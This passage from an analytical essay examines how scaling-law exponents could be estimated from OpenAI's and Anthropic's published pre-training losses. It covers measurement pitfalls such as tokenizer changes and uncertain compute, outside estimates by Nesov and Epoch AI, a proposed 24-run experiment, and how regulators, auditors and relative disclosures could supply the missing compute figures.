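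The slower line is a poor guide to any single year. At 0.022 a year, loss would have fallen by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, but it fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although the models are almost three years apart. Roughly, loss dropped early, stayed flat for a long time except at GPT-4.5, and fell steeply in 2026.

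A trend over time cannot determine γ. If compute grows g-fold a year and better recipes make it h times as effective, the compute law gives

fall in loss per year = γ(L − E)(ln g + ln h)

Suppose that E is 0.6 and the loss is 0.9. A fall in loss of 0.022 a year then fits a γ of 0.178 if effective compute, the combined effect of more compute and better recipes, grows 1.5-fold a year. It fits a γ of 0.05 equally well if effective compute grows 4.3-fold a year.

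The sudden change in slope has several possible explanations. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, gives a mostly mundane one for OpenAI. In this explanation, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. It then solved the problem, applied the accumulated research all at once in a model code-named Spud, and used the computing capacity it had built up for several larger runs. The timing fits, since Spud dates from about March 2026. gw does not claim to know that this explanation is true, but treats it as the default unless there is a better one.

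If gw is right, compute and recipes both improved abruptly within months of each other, and an analyst would have to separate the two jumps. The formula is also consistent with a sharp rise in only one of them.

METR examined an acceleration in Anthropic's capability index, a combined score on many benchmarks, with access to data it could not publish. In a passage quoted in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), METR expressed confidence that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. As dprkay notes, this may not rule out a single jump in compute with the Mythos models. METR's statement is also about capability, not loss.

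OpenAI's loss has broken from its earlier trend, but two capability indices have not broken from theirs. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) describes a hypothesis METR offered on December 5 to explain this. Models may differ in how well they use a long output, which next-token loss does not measure. If the hypothesis is right, the break in the loss curve could be real even though the capability trend did not change.

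### Doubts about the losses

The break could also be partly a measurement artifact. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about scaling, raised this concern about the shape of OpenAI's graph. Mowshowitz doubts it but thinks it is possible, and adds that OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out data.

A small test set affects comparisons between models less than it affects the level of the loss, because every model is tested on the same passages and an unusually hard one raises all their losses. But if the sample happens to favour a type of code that newer models have learned especially well, the loss will fall more from older to newer models than it would on a broader sample.

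Changes to the training data can have the same effect. Raschka expects some future gains in pre-training to come from working out how much code to include. A model trained on more code would probably have a lower loss on OpenAI's codebase, even with the same N, D and C. If the larger models were also trained on more code, that improvement would look like a benefit of scale on a graph of loss against compute.

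Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published losses may not correct for a change of tokenizer. OpenAI used cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and switched to o200k with GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that divides the same code into fewer tokens raises the loss per token, because each token carries more information. If o200k needed 2% fewer tokens for this code, a model that predicted the code as well as before would have a loss about 2% higher, or 0.018 higher at a loss of 0.9. The reported difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is only 0.006, so an uncorrected change of this size would hide most of the improvement between those models. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes in the test text, instead of tokens, would solve the problem.

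Many of the points are probably not separate pre-training runs. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, as do three successive Claude Sonnet models, as one would expect if each group shared a base model. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of model sizes and training compute on LessWrong, also suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic continue pre-training their existing base models. If so, some points are successive stages of one run, and only some of those stages have a near-optimal split between model size and data. The compute exponent γ does not apply to the rest.

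Developers can also shift the loss without changing compute. Kaplan lists several ways to do this in his argument against using loss as a limit on AI development, according to 机器之心. A developer could change how the learning rate decays at the end of training, add a second training objective, or present the test text in a format the model rarely saw in training. Each change could raise the measured loss without making the finished product worse. Kaplan is concerned about future incentives and does not suggest that anyone has manipulated the published curves, but ordinary changes of this kind between model generations would also distort a fitted exponent.

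### What Anthropic has said about compute

When Anthropic published its losses, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and another author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, also said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Many took considerably less. McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses, as IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

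The figure of 10^26 is a legal threshold that California and New York use in their AI laws to decide which models face extra obligations. Anthropic made the disclosure partly to argue for lowering the threshold to 10^25. Estimating γ requires the ratio between two models' compute, which an upper limit does not provide. Anthropic did not say which models fall below the limit. Nesov thinks they probably include Opus 4.5 to 4.8, while the larger Mythos and Fable models may have used more.

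*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread about the announcement, reports McCandlish's clarification that the limit also includes post-training. Post-training compute does not belong on a graph of pre-training loss. OpenAI's o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o but received extensive reinforcement learning. An analyst who plotted total compute would see compute rise while loss stayed the same, and would conclude that γ was zero between the two models.

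Outside estimates supply some of the missing compute figures. According to Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch AI's database, the highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra. About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI considers notable have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models.

The remaining estimates are uncertain, and Anthropic's statement suggests they could also be too high. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he cannot see their data. If he is right, Claude took less compute to train than estimates inferred from benchmark scores indicate.

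### How one outside estimate changed

Nesov's revision of one of his own estimates in the same thread shows how much a careful outsider has to assume. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4.x models, which he describes as mixture-of-experts models, with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After Anthropic's statement, he considered what would have to change if the true figure were a quarter of that.

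| Assumption | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Number format used in training | FP8 | BF16 |
| Computing capacity, in H100 chips | about 50,000 | about 25,000 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Utilization when serving customers | 60% to 70% | about 40% |
| Compute from 6ND (calculated here) | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

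Nesov had expected Anthropic to train in FP8 because NVIDIA had prioritized that format in its Rubin chips, which run 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, whereas older chips usually run twice as fast. Training in BF16 instead halves an H100's peak speed, and also halving the number of chips cuts the compute estimated from hardware to a quarter. The operation count has to fall by the same factor. In the revised version, the model is about 1.4 times smaller, and the training data falls by a factor of 2.9, from 78 trillion tokens to 27 trillion.

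Nesov estimates Anthropic's cost of serving the model from its price and an assumed profit margin. A smaller model would cost less to serve at the same chip utilization, so to keep the margin unchanged he had to assume lower utilization.

If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the earlier assumptions would give a training run of 89 days and the revised ones a run of 85. Both are plausible, so an outsider who checked only whether the chips, the format and the training time were consistent would have no reason to prefer one estimate over the other. Nesov changed his estimate because of a public statement by the developer, not a hardware record.

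His estimate also assumes that Anthropic chose the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, and he uses that ratio to calculate the number of active parameters from compute. The resulting N, D and C will agree with the assumption whatever Anthropic actually did, so they cannot confirm the allocation exponent.

A fourfold error at the top of the range has a large effect on γ. Suppose an analyst compares two models whose recorded compute differs by a factor of 100, and the larger figure is four times too high. The true ratio is only 25, and the estimate of γ is

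log10(25) / log10(100) = 0.70

times the true value, or 30% too low. A true γ of 0.178 would appear as 0.124, and halving the reducible loss would seem to take about 260 times the compute instead of 49. The error is about twice the gap between the two Chinchilla exponents.

Overestimating every model's training compute by the same factor would not change γ. But the smaller models in such a comparison are usually older or open, with known token counts and number formats, while the largest are recent and closed. Overestimates therefore tend to fall on the largest models, which lowers γ. Better training recipes tend to raise it, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

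### An illustration: GPT-4 and GPT-4.5

GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 are the most tempting pair in OpenAI's data, because Mowshowitz and others describe GPT-4.5 mainly as a larger model. The calculation below is only illustrative. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so the table assumes that GPT-4.5 used 3, 10 or 30 times as much as GPT-4. It also assumes that they shared a recipe and a tokenizer, that both had a near-optimal split, and that E was either 0 or 0.6. With losses of 0.91 and 0.876,

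γ = ln[(0.91 − E)/(0.876 − E)] / ln(compute ratio)

| GPT-4.5's compute relative to GPT-4's | γ if E = 0 | γ if E = 0.6 | Further compute to reach a loss of 0.80, E = 0 | Further compute to reach a loss of 0.80, E = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.035 | 0.106 | 14 times | 21 times |
| 10 times | 0.017 | 0.050 | 240 times | 590 times |
| 30 times | 0.011 | 0.034 | 3,300 times | 12,500 times |

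The exponent γ ranges from about 0.01 to 0.11, a factor of nearly ten. The unknown compute ratio and the unknown E contribute about equally to this range, since each changes γ by a factor of three. The compute ratio matters far more than E in a forecast of the compute needed to reach a loss of 0.80 with the same recipe. The estimates in the last two columns differ by a factor of almost 1,000, mostly because of the ratio.

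All the exponents in the table are below the Chinchilla values of 0.154 and 0.178, but this is not evidence against those values. An E of 0.7 also fits the published losses, and it would give a γ of 0.16 if the compute ratio were 3. In addition, the Chinchilla experiments measured loss on a broad mixture of text, whereas OpenAI measured it on code.

Smaller uncertainties also matter because the two losses are so close. The published loss for GPT-4 appears to be rounded to two decimal places, so the true value could be between 0.905 and 0.915. That changes γ by about 15% in either direction. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer before GPT-4.5. If the new tokenizer needed 2% fewer tokens and OpenAI did not correct for this, the exponents for E = 0 should be about 50% higher.

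The table doesn't account for better training recipes either. The two models were released almost two years apart. If efficiency tripled each year, the exponents in the row for a compute ratio of 10 would fall by about half.

### What the losses can constrain

Without compute, neither company's curve gives a value for γ. The losses do set an upper limit on the irreducible loss E, which must be lower than any loss a model has reached on the same text. If the standard formula holds, E is below 0.732 for OpenAI's code and below 0.225 for Anthropic's. These limits are too loose to help much, because moving E from 0 to 0.6 in the GPT-4 example tripled γ, and both values of E are within the limit.

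The published losses are still enough to rule out some simple readings of the data. If GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 shared a recipe and each used ten times the compute of the one before, the three-model formula, in which E cancels out, would give a γ of 0.37 and an E of 0.85. OpenAI has since trained several models with losses below 0.85, so at least one of those assumptions is wrong.

If three models share one recipe, their losses restrict the possible ratios of their training compute. For any E between 0 and 0.73, compute must have grown by 1.8 to 2.2 times as many orders of magnitude from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, GPT-4 used roughly 60 to 160 times as much as GPT-3.5. Rounding in the published losses widens the range of 1.8 to 2.2 to about 1.4 to 2.9. Compute figures outside the wider range would be evidence that the recipe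 had changed or that the losses were not comparable. They would not be evidence about γ, because changing γ multiplies both increases in orders of magnitude by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged.

The 2026 losses also suggest that OpenAI did more than enlarge GPT-4.5. Even in the table's least demanding case, with an E of 0 and a compute ratio of 3, reaching GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 would take 58 times GPT-4.5's compute. At the 4.3-fold yearly growth that Our World in Data reports for notable models, compute would have grown about 13-fold in the 21 months between the two releases. Better recipes or data, an unusually large jump in compute, or some combination would have to explain the rest. An uncorrected tokenizer change of 2% would weaken this argument considerably by reducing the 58 to about 14.

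A simpler sign that Anthropic's recipes changed is that Opus 5.5 has a lower loss than Fable 5 (0.243 compared with 0.250), although Fable is the larger line of models. If Opus 5.5 also took less compute, an analyst who compared only those two models would find that loss rises with compute. Nesov suspects that Anthropic trained Opus 5.5 with methods that made compute about three times as effective and that became available only after it had pre-trained Fable 5.

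## What data would settle the exponents

Estimating γ requires both losses and compute figures for several models trained with one recipe. Outsiders have only the losses for the leading closed models, and for most of the well-documented open models they have compute figures but too few comparable losses. Filling these gaps requires a short record of each training run and a set of runs designed to separate the exponents, because ordinary product releases rarely vary in the ways needed to do that.

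### A record for each training run

Each run's parameter count, token count and loss are enough to fit the standard formula. The other fields in the table let someone who did not train the model check those numbers.

| Field | Uncertainty it removes |
|---|---|
| Active and total parameters, with embeddings listed separately | Which N belongs in 6ND (for Beam, the wrong choice inflates the operation count 21-fold) |
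| Tokens processed, and how many were repeats | Whether D counts the dataset once or counts every pass over it |
| Chip type and chip-hours of the final run | Whether N and D are plausible, since peak speed sets a ceiling on compute |
| Number format in each phase | A factor of two in peak speed |
| Utilization measured on the chips | The usual guess of 20% to 60%, a factor of three |
| Compute in each phase of training | How much of the total went to post-training |
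| Loss of the base model on a shared text, with the tokenizer | Differences between test texts, and changes in how much text a token covers |

The utilization figure has to come from activity counters on the chips, because a compute estimate based on model FLOPs utilization (MFU) only reproduces 6ND. The counters also include operations spent recomputing activations, so the developer should state whether the program recomputed any.

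The loss is the hardest field to standardize. Outsiders can measure it for models with public weights. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared the losses of open base models with their benchmark performance over time, and got similar results whether the test text was code, web pages or miscellaneous training data. For closed models, the developer or an assessor with access would have to measure it. The test text must be new to every model, which is easiest to ensure with material written after the developers collected their training data. The loss should be given per byte as well as per token.

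Even if all models are evaluated on the same text, the exponent has to be estimated from models trained with the same recipe, because differences in training data affect the loss on any text.

### The experiment

A developer usually trains its main model once, at one size and with one amount of data. Testing the exponents requires a series of models trained at increasing compute budgets, including repeated runs and some models deliberately made too large or too small for their budget. The following design would be enough, with sizes given relative to the expected best size for each budget.

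| Compute per run (FLOP) | Model sizes | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.1, 0.3, 1, 2 and 5 times the best size, with the middle one trained three times | 7 |
| 10^20 | The same | 7 |
| 10^21 | The same | 7 |
| 10^22 | The best size, trained twice | 2 |
| 10^23 | The best size | 1 |

The 24 runs take 1.28 × 10^23 FLOP in total, only 28% more than the largest run alone. At 40% utilization in BF16, that is about 90,000 H100 chip-hours, or $180,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A university group with outside funding could easily afford this.

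Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models for *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, with budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP each. Even if every model had used the highest budget, together they would have used about a quarter of the compute of a single 10^23 FLOP run. Fewer runs over a wider range of budgets would be a better use of that compute for measuring γ.

The unbalanced models help to locate the best size, which the experimenter can only guess beforehand. At 10^21 FLOP, a model twice the best size would have a loss about 0.015 too high, and making that mistake at only one budget would bend the curve.

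Unbalanced models also let us estimate α and β separately, which balanced models do not. At 10^21 FLOP, with the constants from the Chinchilla replication, three pairs of exponents that all give a γ of 0.178 predict these increases in loss over a model of the best size.

| Exponents | A tenth of the best size | Five times the best size |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.25, β = 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| α = 0.356, β = 0.356 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
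| α = 0.62, β = 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Results from the small model distinguish the last pair from the others, and results from the large model distinguish the first pair. The large model is limited to five times the best size because a model ten times the best size would get only about 0.2 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter had unusually high losses and distorted the fit.

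Repeated runs differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. They show how much the loss varies by chance, so an analyst can tell whether a departure from the curve is real.

Before training the last run, the experimenter should fit the formula to the first 23 and publish a predicted loss with an interval. At 10^23 FLOP, the two rival Chinchilla curves differ by about 0.04 in predicted loss. Marin's Delphi forecast was within 0.2% (about 0.005) of the actual loss at the same budget, so a prediction made this way can be precise enough to provide evidence against one of the curves.

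### How accurate the compute figures must be

The two values of γ, 0.154 and 0.178, differ by 0.024, which is two standard errors if the standard error is 0.012 and three if it is 0.008. The table gives original calculations of the standard error for this design, using only the models of the best size and fitting E, K and γ together. The assumptions are the replication's constants, a random variation in loss of 0.005 between repeated runs, and an independent compute error for each budget that repeating a run does not reduce.

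| Typical error in compute at each budget | Standard error of γ | Standard errors between 0.154 and 0.178 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 0.0075 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 0.012 | 2.0 |
| 40% | 0.036 | 0.7 |

One ladder of 24 runs is therefore enough if its compute figures are accurate to 5%, and barely enough at 10%. The 40% row matches the average disagreement Erben and colleagues found between hardware and operation counts. At that accuracy, separating the two values by two standard errors would take about nine independent ladders.

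These limits apply only to errors that differ between budgets. Chip utilization often differs between small and large runs, so a single average for all the runs would not be good enough.

Compute records must be much more accurate when the models span a narrower range. With three models and perfectly measured losses, the tolerable error in compute is 16% for a span of five orders of magnitude, 10% for a span of four, 6% for three and under 3% for two.

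The small models have to stay in the ladder even if the question is about very large ones. If a developer multiplied all five budgets by 1,000, so that they ran from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, the reducible losses would be 3.4 times smaller. Random variation in loss would then give the exponent a standard error of 0.014, even with perfect compute records. It would be better to keep the small runs and add a large one at the top.

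### What developers could publish

A series of academic training runs at increasing compute can settle the exponents for the recipe it uses, up to about 10^23 FLOP. Only the developers can run the same test on their own recipes and with the largest amounts of compute.

Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026), of Our World in Data, argue in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that AI companies should have to report publicly how much computing power they use, which is the simplest missing number. Ritchie (2026) writes in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies already know how much compute went into each model, because regulators require it, and could publish the figures the same day. In a chart of the leading models over time, Ritchie found no compute figure that came directly from a company, and almost no estimate of any kind for models from the past year.

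Ritchie wants the figures to find out whether progress comes mainly from compute or from better methods. Chip factories, data centers and power grids take time to build, so progress that depends on compute has a much tighter speed limit than progress from better methods.

One compute total per model would help a great deal for that purpose, but less for the exponents. Combining the totals with the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published would show how fast loss fell relative to compute, but part of that fall came from better recipes and data. The totals would probably also include post-training. In a comment on Ritchie's post, Kevin Lacker doubts that companies would all count FLOP the same way, which is a reason to ask for the whole record instead of the total.

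METR has concentrated on the loss. Cotra and Denain discuss what data would help to interpret OpenAI's curve, and Cotra has said that other companies should publish theirs. Zvi Mowshowitz asks the same of Google and others. He doesn't mind if the numbers aren't comparable between companies at first, because he cares most about the relative path within one model family. That path also matters most for γ, provided that the models share a recipe.

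Davidson, of the research group Forethought, asks for something closer to an experiment to measure how much algorithms have improved. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and its next one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. According to the scaling curve for the 2025 algorithms, they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the new algorithms look about three times as efficient. But some algorithms help more at larger scale, so part of that gain may come from the extra compute. Davidson therefore wants the company to run the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 budget too. If the old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller run, the gain at constant compute is 2.5 times.

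The two runs of the 2026 algorithms would share a recipe, which is rare among published models, but they are too close together to give γ. Even if E were known, random variation of 0.005 in each loss would leave an error of about 40% in γ. The old scaling curve is the more valuable part of Davidson's request, because a developer can draw it only if it has trained a ladder of models. Publishing the compute and loss for each point behind the curve would give outsiders most of what they need.

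### Regulators' files

The EU's AI Act already requires developers to measure compute. As Erben and colleagues explain, the act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and the model's provider must notify the European Commission. These notifications could become the most complete set of compute figures for large models, but they are poorly suited to testing exponents.

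The threshold excludes the small models that a ladder needs. The highest current estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the notifications would cover about two orders of magnitude of compute. Over that range, the replication's law predicts that the reducible loss would fall from about 0.09 to 0.04. Both figures are close to the standard error of 0.03 in E, so even a perfect set of notifications would constrain γ only weakly without data from smaller models trained with the same recipes.

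The act also calls for cumulative compute. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that contributes directly to the deployed model's parameters, unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. This makes sense for legislation about capabilities, but fitting a scaling law for pre-training loss requires the pre-training share separately. They also propose that companies notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training. The developer would have to replace the planned figure from that stage with a measured total after the run.

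Accuracy is a smaller problem. If a regulator accepted figures within 30% of the truth, and nine out of ten figures met that standard, the typical error would be about 17%. That is too large for the ladder above, but much smaller than the error in most outside estimates. Erben and colleagues suggest verifying the figures by comparing hardware and operation counts, monitoring large computing clusters, and protecting whistleblowers.

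None of this helps the public unless someone releases the figures. Ritchie says hardly anyone outside the companies and a handful of regulators can tell where progress is coming from. A regulator could help without naming any model, for example by publishing how closely hardware and operation counts agree across all notifications. That would show how much error to expect when only one is available.

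### Assessors and auditors

Outside assessors could see the full records without making them public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk-assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor measurements such as how Anthropic divides its compute between activities.

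An assessor with this access could compare the chip-hours with 6ND for each run in a scaling ladder and repeat the fit, but might not be free to publish all of the results. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had been asked to leave out.

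If an assessment of scaling exponents had the same terms, readers might learn that a company's small-scale exponent had held at large scale, without seeing the plotted points. This would still be useful, because the assessor would have checked the compute figures independently. But other researchers could not refit the formula to the same data, which is how Besiroglu and colleagues found the errors in the Chinchilla fit.

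Several proposals would give auditors better hardware records. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that third parties verify the reports. The aim is to make it possible to slow AI development and check that companies comply. The published figures would be totals for each purpose, so they would not show how much compute any one model used.

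The underlying records would be much more useful. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a company database with an entry for every job, including the chip type, chip-hours, model and data. One illustrative entry is a research job that used 96,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA GB200 chips. An auditor could add up the entries for one training run to get a hardware record that does not depend on the reported N and D. The number format and measured utilization would have to come from elsewhere, or from extra columns in the database.

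Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. That figure is for how a company divides its compute, and the error for a single run could be larger. If the records were equally accurate for single runs, they would be accurate enough for the 24-run design.

### Evidence from chips and power

Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company uses without its cooperation. Epoch AI does this for five developers and explains its method in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). For OpenAI, it starts with the 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity the company reported for the end of 2025. It assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year followed the mix NVIDIA was selling, allows for a delay between sale and installation, and divides the power among the chip types. The resulting estimate is equivalent to 1.74 million H100 chips,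 with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

Epoch AI also estimated this from OpenAI's reported cloud computing spending. For the end of 2025 this gave 1.64 million, close to the first result. For the end of 2024, the power method gave 384,000 and the spending method 506,000, a difference of about 30%.

The evidence for Anthropic is less consistent. OpenAI said in a memo to investors that Anthropic's capacity was 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year.

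These estimates cover everything a company runs, including experiments and serving customers. If OpenAI had used its whole end-of-2025 capacity for one training run, in BF16 at 40% utilization, it could have performed 5.4 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. That is nearly six times the highest estimate for any model, so this upper limit is too high to rule out any plausible figure.

Records of a single site come closer to settling the exponents. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. An outsider would still need to know which model the chips were training, on which days and at what utilization. This evidence can show that a claimed amount of compute exceeds a company's capacity, but it cannot provide the compute ratios between runs that determine γ.

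### Secrecy and relative compute

The companies' main stated reason for withholding data is competition. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's losses gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but says the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, which is also why a rival would want to see it alongside compute. A competitor that knew both could judge how efficient the training recipe was, and N would help it estimate what the model costs to run.

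Much of this conflict disappears if a developer publishes compute only in relative terms, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, because this leaves γ unchanged. Similarly, multiplying N and D each by its own secret constant changes A and B but not α or β, so a developer could reveal both exponents without revealing the size of any model or its best number of tokens per parameter.

A developer could even disguise the losses by subtracting one secret constant from all of them and multiplying the results by another. Outsiders could still estimate γ, because for three evenly spaced models it depends only on the ratio (L₁ − L₂)/(L₂ − L₃), which the disguise doesn't change. They could also test whether the curve still fit at the largest budget, but they could not find E or compare the model with a competitor's.

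The hardware check also works with relative figures. If one run's 6ND is 100 times another's, the product of its chip-hours, peak speed and measured utilization should also be about 100 times as large, once repeated operations are excluded. An assessor could check each ratio against the original logs and publish the error without revealing the company's absolute figures.

A single absolute compute figure for any model in the series would reveal the undisclosed figures for all the others. A company that files such a figure with a regulator, or releases the weights and token count of one small model, would have to assume that competitors might eventually work out the rest of the figures.
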